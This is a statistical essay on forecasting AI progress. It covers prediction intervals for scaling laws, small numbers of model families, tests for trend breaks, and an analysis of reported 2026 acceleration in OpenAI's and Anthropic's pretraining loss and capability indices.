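A correct interval for the curve is still too narrow for predicting a new model's result. Bryant and Liu point out that the bootstrap measures how much the fit varies, not how widely new results scatter around it. With 100 independent results and a constant curve, the 95 percent interval is about $\pm 0.2\sigma$ for the curve but about $\pm 2\sigma$ for a new result. More data would shrink the first interval towards zero but hardly change the second.

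For a model from a new family, the expected squared miss is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{f}) + m^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The expected squared error of a prediction includes the uncertainty in the fitted curve, the squared error from using the wrong formula, the variance of the family's shock, and the variance of the model's own error. A bootstrap covers only the uncertainty in the curve. Adding the scatter of residuals within families covers the model's own error, and a mixed-effects model can cover the family's shock. The error from using the wrong formula is the hardest to estimate, because the formula may fit well within the range of the data and fail beyond it.

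Conformal prediction estimates the total forecast error by fitting the law to part of the data and predicting the rest. The analyst then uses the errors in those predictions to set the width of the interval. The method needs no particular error distribution, but the new error must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Randomly chosen held-out runs don't meet this condition when the new model is larger than all the others, because they have both smaller and larger runs around them. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a slightly bent curve, an interval based on random held-out runs would reflect the misfit of up to 0.002 within the data, but not the misfit of 0.014 two doublings beyond the data.

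Bryant and Liu therefore take their errors from the direction of extrapolation. They sort the runs by compute, for example, fit the law to the lowest 40 percent, and predict all the others. They then move the cut up in steps of 5 percentage points until it reaches 85 percent. From the pooled errors $\log \hat{L} - \log L$, they take the 5th and 95th percentiles, $q_-$ and $q_+$, with a small correction for sample size. The 90 percent interval for a new run is

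$$\left[\hat{L}\,e^{-q_+},\ \hat{L}\,e^{-q_-}\right]$$

If the law has usually predicted too high a loss for larger models, the interval extends further below the prediction than above it. It can therefore account for a wrong formula, which a bootstrap interval can't do.

The 90 percent figure is only approximate, however. On a grid of 400 runs, the procedure produces about 1,500 errors from 240 distinct runs and uses each of the largest runs ten times. It also pools short and long extrapolations, so the interval may be too wide for the next size up and too narrow for a much larger one. Errors from a single developer's runs also don't reflect differences between developers.

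Related runs can be held out together, as Zhang and colleagues did. They removed all four runs of one model size, refitted the law to the other 16, predicted the missing four, and repeated this for each size. The average error was 0.66 percent. Only one of the five tests predicted a size above the fitted range. It used models with up to 366 million parameters to predict one with 1.27 billion, with an average error of 0.53 percent. An error of that size is about 7 percent of the loss above the floor for the run with the most data.

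### When there are only a few families

Methods based on families work poorly when there are only four or five families. For example, a wild bootstrap test of whether a slope is zero can assign one random sign to each family, but four families give only $2^4 = 16$ sign patterns. The pattern with all plus signs reproduces the original data, and the one with all minus signs gives an equally extreme result in the other direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore $2/16$, or 0.125. Running 4,000 resamples doesn't lower this limit because it only repeats the same 16 patterns. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six families, and one below 0.01 requires at least eight.

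Some analysts multiply each family's residuals by one of six values instead of two, which gives 1,296 patterns for four families. This allows smaller p-values but adds no information about how families differ.

The same limit affects tests within a model family. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which studies whether more capable models make worse forecasts, compares the observed ranking of related models with every possible ranking. With $N$ models, the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/N!$, or 0.083 for four models. For its wider comparisons, the paper resamples 26 to 29 whole models, which correctly avoids counting thousands of answers as independent. But it still treats models from the same lineage as independent.

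Resampling four families with replacement gives intervals that are too narrow, although it doesn't impose a minimum p-value in the same way. There are only 35 different combinations of families, and any given family is missing from 32 percent of the resamples. If family averages are normally distributed, a nominal 95 percent interval for the overall average contains the true value only about 80 percent of the time.

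Conformal prediction is also limited by the number of families. If the analyst holds out each of four families in turn and records one error for each, a fifth family's error has about a one-in-five chance of being the largest in absolute size. An interval that extends by the largest of the four absolute errors on each side of the prediction therefore has about 80 percent coverage. For 90 percent, the analyst needs nine families, or 19 if each end of the interval is set separately, as Bryant and Liu do.

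Mixed models can fail less visibly. With four families of five and a true correlation of 0.3, the standard method (restricted maximum likelihood) will estimate the family variance as zero about 20% of the time. The software then reports the same narrow interval it would report if the errors were independent.

### Using a range of correlations

When the data can't determine the within-family correlation $\rho$, evidence from other data sets can help. The leaderboard estimates discussed earlier ranged from about 0.19 to 0.53. A Beta(2, 4) distribution would be a reasonable prior for published models. It has a mean of 0.33 and puts 90 percent of the probability between 0.08 and 0.66. A good controlled sweep would justify lower values, as would a law that already includes features on which families differ, such as the amount of training data.

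A prior prevents the estimate from collapsing to zero, but with four families it will also strongly influence the interval, so the analyst should show how the result changes with $\rho$. Suppose a fitted exponent is 0.027 higher than a reference value, with a textbook standard error of 0.010. The data come from four families of five models each, and all the models in a family are the same size.

| Assumed $\rho$ | Standard error | 95 percent interval for the difference |
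|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.007 to 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.004 to 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | −0.002 to 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | −0.007 to 0.061 |

The interval excludes zero only if $\rho$ is below about 0.22. Four families are too few to estimate $\rho$ precisely, so reporting this threshold is more honest than reporting a single interval based on one value of $\rho$. It also lets readers apply their own judgement about how closely the models are related.

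### Can a small data set support a complex error model?

The objection that a small data set can't support these methods is partly right. Twenty models have 190 pairwise correlations, too many to estimate from 20 residuals. Separate random slopes are also hard to justify when most families have only three or four sizes.

But assuming independence also means choosing values for all 190 correlations, by setting them to zero. Assuming a single correlation within families is usually more plausible, and the analyst can fix its value instead of estimating it. Cluster-robust standard errors don't change the fitted curve, so they can't make it overfit. If the assumed correlation is somewhat wrong, a mixed model's curve is generally less precise but still unbiased, as long as the formula is right and family effects are unrelated to model size.

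A more complex error model should be used only if it improves predictions. Bryant and Liu note that extra constants automatically improve the fit to the training runs, so they judge formulas by their predictions for held-out runs. An analyst can test error models the same way, by leaving out whole families and checking whether 90 percent intervals contain about 90 percent of the results without being needlessly wide. If there are too few families for this check, a simple curve with a range of correlations is a better choice than a complicated model.

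### What a published fit should report

- The loss of every run, with its developer, base model, seed and date, and a label for results that come from the same training run.
- The unrounded constants, the formula, the penalty used in fitting, and any runs left out.
- The number of results, separate training runs and families.
- The unit of resampling, and whether the analyst drew with replacement or rescaled the spread.
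- The estimated within-family correlation and its interval, or the results for several assumed values.
- Separate intervals for the curve, for a new model from a known family, and for a model from a new family.
- Forecast errors for whole held-out families and for models larger than those in the fit, with the distance of each extrapolation.
- Whatever all the runs have in common, such as training text or test code, since none of these intervals covers an error from that source.

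## Judging whether a forecast miss is noise or a change in the trend

Suppose a forecaster has fitted a curve to 20 models, five from each of four developers. Each model's error has two independent parts, one common to all of its developer's models and one of its own, and each part has a standard deviation of 0.15. A fifth developer then releases five models, which beat the forecast by 0.25 on average. If the forecaster knows the curve's slope and has estimated only its level, the variance of this average miss is

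$$0.15^2\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + 0.15^2\left(\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{20}\right) \approx 0.034$$

The first term comes from differences between developers and the second from differences between individual models. The standard deviation is 0.184, so the miss is 1.4 standard deviations. A forecaster who treats all the errors as independent gets a standard deviation of 0.106, so the same miss is 2.4 standard deviations.

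If errors are normally distributed, about one forecast in 55 misses by 2.4 standard deviations or more in either direction, and about one in six misses by 1.4 or more. If the forecaster also has to estimate the standard deviation from only four developers, more than one forecast in four misses by 1.4 or more.

| New results that beat the forecast by 0.25 on average | Size of the miss, errors treated as independent | Size of the miss, developer errors counted |
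|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.2 standard deviations | 1.1 |
| Five models from one new developer | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 models from one new developer | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Five models from five new developers | 2.4 | 2.0 |

For a single new model, the two calculations give similar standard deviations (0.217 and 0.227), because one model has its full error variance either way. The difference matters when the forecaster averages several models from the new developer. Adding more of them gives stronger evidence that this developer is ahead of the fitted curve, but little evidence about whether the next developer will be.

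A miss of 1.4 standard deviations doesn't prove that the trend is unchanged, either. If the whole field had moved up by 0.25, a test on five models from one developer would detect the shift only about 27 percent of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80 percent would take more than 20 new developers with five models each, because the old curve was fit to only four developers, which leaves its level uncertain.

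### Searching for the date of a break

An analyst who suspects a trend break can add a bend to the fitted line:

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau) + e_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the date of the break and $c$ is the change in slope. If the analyst chose $\tau$ before seeing the data and the errors are independent, an estimate of $c$ about two standard errors from zero is significant at the 5 percent level.

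More often the analyst tries every possible date and keeps the best fit. If the trend hasn't changed, this search picks the date where noise looks most like a break. With ten independent tests, at least one would pass the two-standard-error threshold 40 percent of the time. Neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. When the search covers the middle 70 percent of dates in a long series and looks for a sudden change in the average, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5 percent requires a threshold of almost three standard errors.

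For a short series with irregular release dates, the analyst can find the threshold by simulation. The analyst generates thousands of series with the real release dates and no break, runs the same search on each, and records the largest ratio of $c$ to its standard error. The threshold is the value that only 5 percent of these ratios exceed. If the simulated errors don't have the same dependence as the real ones, the threshold will usually be too low.

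Persistent errors produce false breaks even when the analyst fixed the date in advance. For example, an analyst might have 16 quarterly results from a random walk whose drift never changes, and fit one line to the first eight and another to the last eight. If $\sigma$ is the size of a typical shock, the textbook standard error for the difference between the slopes is about $0.18\sigma$, but the actual standard deviation of that difference is about $0.56\sigma$. A test at the 5 percent level would therefore find a break roughly half the time. Comparing the average gain before and after the date avoids this error, but with eight gains on each side, the drift has to change by about $\sigma$ per quarter to reach significance.

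The simplest protection is to fix the suspected date of the change and test it on models released afterwards. For example, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report on time horizons gave a doubling time of seven months and mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported the idea. METR's later update found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models and included a separate estimate for models from 2025 alone. The 2025 models are much better evidence than the original six data points because the suspicion wasn't based on them.

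### Did capabilities accelerate in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first three are a straight line, a line with at most one break at a date estimated from the data, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) and one for all others. The other five can bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

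To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data and predicted the later results, then added one observation to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

The study also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the records into daily values. Epoch AI then checked the rankings by dropping single models or, in the daily series, consecutive days making up 10 percent of the data. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials.

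Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on these the pair of lines generally predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the data don't establish a single growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, at such restricted conditions. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

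This is good evidence that one straight line no longer describes the data, but weaker evidence about what replaced it, because the prediction errors depend on one another. The ECI test starts in June 2024, so it covers fewer than four separate six-month periods, however many overlapping windows it contains. A 10 percent block is only about four months long, so no single deletion would remove the effect of a shock that lifted a whole year's models.

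The eight curves don't include a random walk with drift. After one lasting advance, a straight line fitted mostly to older models would keep predicting too low, and a curve with a jump or bend would do better even if the underlying pace had stayed the same. Adding a random walk with drift as a ninth candidate would test for this. The three measures that agree also share many models and focus mostly on programming and mathematics, so they aren't three independent findings.

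The date of the break is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024 and that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, between those dates, in September. Splitting the models by type avoids a search for the best date, but Epoch AI chose that split after progress had visibly sped up.

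### Could it have been luck?

Joel Becker of METR doubts that reinforcement learning explains the apparent bend in METR's time horizon trend around 2024. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he offers "dumb luck" as one of three other explanations. He argues that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably tell a trend break from a noisy continuation.

Whether 20 points are enough to detect a change in the trend depends mainly on how long the errors last. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5 months halfway through 20 quarterly results, and the typical error is half a doubling, the change in slope is about 5.5 standard errors when the errors are independent around each line. That is clear even after allowing for the search for the date of the change. If the errors instead add up as a random walk, the same change is only about 1.9 standard errors. Becker's argument holds if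 much of each error persists, but not if the errors are mostly luck on individual tests.

He also says that luck becomes a less plausible explanation as data accumulate, and more data have since come in. If luck had caused the bend, later models should have drifted back towards the old slope. But METR found no trend break in the ECI in early 2026, so the faster pace seems to have continued.

Becker's other two explanations have held up better. One is that METR's most informative tasks have come to resemble the tasks on which developers train their models, since both must be easy to mark automatically. The other is that some of METR's harder tasks favour AI, for example by providing a scoring program that the model can run any number of times. On either explanation, the measured gains are real but narrower than they look, and a more representative set of tasks should show slower progress.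 The straight line on WeirdML V2 is some evidence for this. If reasoning training had raised capability generally, new benchmarks that developers haven't targeted should show the faster slope too.

### Does a plateau fit equally well?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

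$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. Growth starts to slow at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. The fit's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

These two figures don't show which curve is better, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted their curve to the horizon and METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. A 20 percent miss on a 100-minute horizon has 10,000 times the squared error of a 20 percent miss on a one-minute horizon, so the longest horizons dominate the comparison. METR didn't fit its curve to minimise those errors. The S-curve also has an extra constant, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the models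 used to fit it.

Results from newer models have ruled out this particular curve. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, reached about 14 hours.

Ge and colleagues also propose a version that is harder to dismiss, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of such curves can keep growing almost exponentially while one technology takes over from another, and flattens only after the last one matures. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

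If that model is right, horizons should double less and less often after mid-2026 unless there is a new breakthrough. But METR's longest task takes people about 30 hours, so the test can't fully measure horizons beyond that range, and measured horizons might flatten because it has no harder tasks. Broader scores show no plateau so far, and the loss data below are hard to reconcile with the idea that base models have been levelling off since late 2024.

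### One surprising model and one developer's trend

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months, according to Anthropic's own version of the ECI (the AECI), which probably uses more internal benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an analysis from that spring, gives four possible explanations: a fluke, an unusually large one-off increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks progressively easier to learn, and AI making researchers much more productive. It favours the first two and recommends checking whether the next one or two major releases are also above the trend.

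If the miss was a fluke, the next models should fall back to the old trend line. After a one-off jump, they should stay above it by a constant amount, and if the trend has become faster, the gap should grow. The later scores listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, allow a rough test. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AECI rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months, or about 16 points a year.

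| Model | Date (2026) | AECI | Old line extended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | 161.5 | 8.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 | 164.1 | 10.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 | 165.4 | 12.0 |

The growing gap is evidence against both a fluke and a single jump. The old slope is uncertain because it comes from three closely related models, but the gap would be constant only if that slope were about 30 points a year.

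A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and finds that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. Two of the unnamed models on that graph share dates with public models, and dprkay takes them to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. If so, the graph has fewer independent results than points.

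*nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company led the field after its own slope rose, so a line through the best scores follows OpenAI first and then Anthropic. That line is not evidence that the whole field doubled its pace twice.

On this account, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Each developer's trend should then have one break followed by a straight line, and a developer that adopts the method next year should show its break then. If AI assistance with research were the main cause, the slopes should keep getting steeper, including OpenAI's. We can't yet tell these accounts apart from the scores since June, because a few months of rapid growth fit either a new straight line or a curve that is still getting steeper.

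### OpenAI's loss data

A different break appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. Each loss measures how well a base model predicts held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to the data for 13 models. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

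Luck in individual training runs is a poor explanation for the fall in loss between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026. The loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761, but at the old rate it would have reached only about 0.867. The difference of 0.106 is nearly five years of progress at that rate. It is also about 13 times the variation between random seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, although that experiment used a much smaller model and different text.

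However, the 13 results are not independent. GPT-4o and o1 both have losses of about 0.904, almost the same as o3's, so the three probably share a base model or have closely related ones. With only a few separate base models, estimates of the break date and the slopes are very uncertain, even if the recent fall is beyond doubt.

The two connected lines also can't represent a sudden drop. If the loss had fallen by 0.067 all at once and then returned to the old rate for nine months, the second line would still have a slope of about 0.156 a year, assuming evenly spaced models. The actual fall seems to have continued over several models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and began to improve with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5, at around 0.876. Most of the decline to Astra's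 0.761 therefore came after GPT-5.5, and the newest internal model has reached 0.732.

Measurement problems could explain part of the contrast between the old and new slopes. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out data set is small, and mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have adjusted for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5 percent, or 0.045. That would offset two years of progress at the old rate and make the old slope look too shallow. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

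A change in the training text is another possibility. If OpenAI increased the share of code in that text, predictions of the company's own code could improve more than predictions of other text. Measuring the same models on ordinary prose would show whether this happened.

### Two years of research arriving at once

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the METR analysis should have included a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and after fixing the problems it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power it had already built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for another large training run, and calls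 the mundane explanation "the null hypothesis to beat".

The explanation fits both the timing of the faster fall and the long flat stretch before it. If it is right, the low gains before 2026 and the high gains afterwards had a shared cause, and the flat stretch was not the normal rate. METR's fitted lines imply an average fall of about 0.043 a year over the whole period. Once the backlog is gone, the loss should therefore fall at a rate closer to 0.043 than to 0.156 a year, and it should not rise back to the old line.

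Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. If the new models lie on the same loss-compute curve as the old ones, OpenAI started training with more compute, and the scaling law still holds even though the trend over time has broken. If they lie below that curve, OpenAI's methods or data have improved.

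### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's data are a partial test of whether the cause was specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports that the company's model losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The rate of decline roughly doubled, from about 0.020 to 0.043 a year.

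This comparison slightly overstates the recent rate, because Anthropic dates the internal model by when it existed inside the company and the older models by their release. If the internal model were released three months after that date, the recent rate measured to its release would be about 0.030 a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But each company's loss fell by nearly 20 percent a year after early 2026. Before that, OpenAI's had fallen by about 2 percent a year and Anthropic's by 7 percent. Much of the difference between OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration and Anthropic's twofold acceleration therefore comes from OpenAI's unusually flat earlier trend, as METR also suggests.

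Both facts are compatible with a backlog at OpenAI plus some faster progress at both companies. A backlog at OpenAI can't by itself explain Anthropic's speed-up. Larger training runs may not explain it either, since 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than $10^{26}$ operations each. Kaplan attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, but it's still unclear how much AI helped to find them.

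### Loss fell faster, but capability scores did not

If better pretraining makes models more capable, a break in the loss trend should be matched by a break in the capability trend. Techkoll reports that METR found no such capability break in early 2026, either in the ECI or in METR's own capability index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues describe in their November update. The scores of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index are consistent with this, rising by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely moved, and by about 17 points a year from o3 to Astra, while the loss fell sharply.

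Reinforcement learning can raise capability without lowering loss. For example, o3 had a higher AECI score than GPT-4.5 (149 compared with 137) despite a much higher loss (0.902 compared with 0.876). But reinforcement learning comes after the training stage that the loss measures, so nostalgebraist's explanation of the ECI breaks doesn't account for the break in loss.

In a research note of 5 December, METR offered a possible reason for the mismatch. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance at OpenAI between this kind of progress and reductions in loss has varied over time.

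The hypothesis fits the contrast between o3 and GPT-4.5. But it explains the smooth capability trend in 2026 only if gains from using more tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from one to the other, but we may also be assuming a coincidence just to preserve the link between loss and capability. Scoring models under a fixed limit on output tokens would test the hypothesis. If it is right, OpenAI's capability scores under a tight limit should show a break in early 2026, even if scores without a limit don't.

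There may also be too little data to see a break in capability. The data cover only about nine months of models after the break in loss, and an index built from benchmarks is noisier than a loss measured on fixed text.

### What the next models should show

The explanations for the break in OpenAI's loss imply forecasts that are different enough to be useful. Each forecast starts from the internal model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026 and applies to OpenAI's best internal model six months later.

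| Explanation | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Stored research and unused compute at OpenAI | Once the backlog is used up, a fall of about 0.02 in six months, to 0.71; no similar break at developers without a backlog |
| A lasting increase in the pace of pretraining | A fall of about 0.08, to 0.65; similar acceleration at several developers |
| More code in the training text | A much smaller break when the same models predict ordinary prose |
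| An uncorrected change of tokenizer | A steeper old trend when OpenAI measures loss per character, but still a fast fall in 2026 |

If using up the backlog takes another training run, the loss could fall between 0.65 and 0.71, and the forecaster would have to wait for the model after that. Results from Google or another developer would help show whether the whole field has changed pace.

Company policy could now affect the trend as well. Pachocki proposes that developers use loss to set common limits, which they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan warns that a limit would make loss a less reliable measure, because a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at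 least six weeks. At Anthropic's recent rate of improvement, a six-week delay alone would leave the loss about 0.005 above the trend, as large as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A forecaster should record such delays before the result arrives, so that a planned pause isn't later mistaken for a slowdown in the technology itself.
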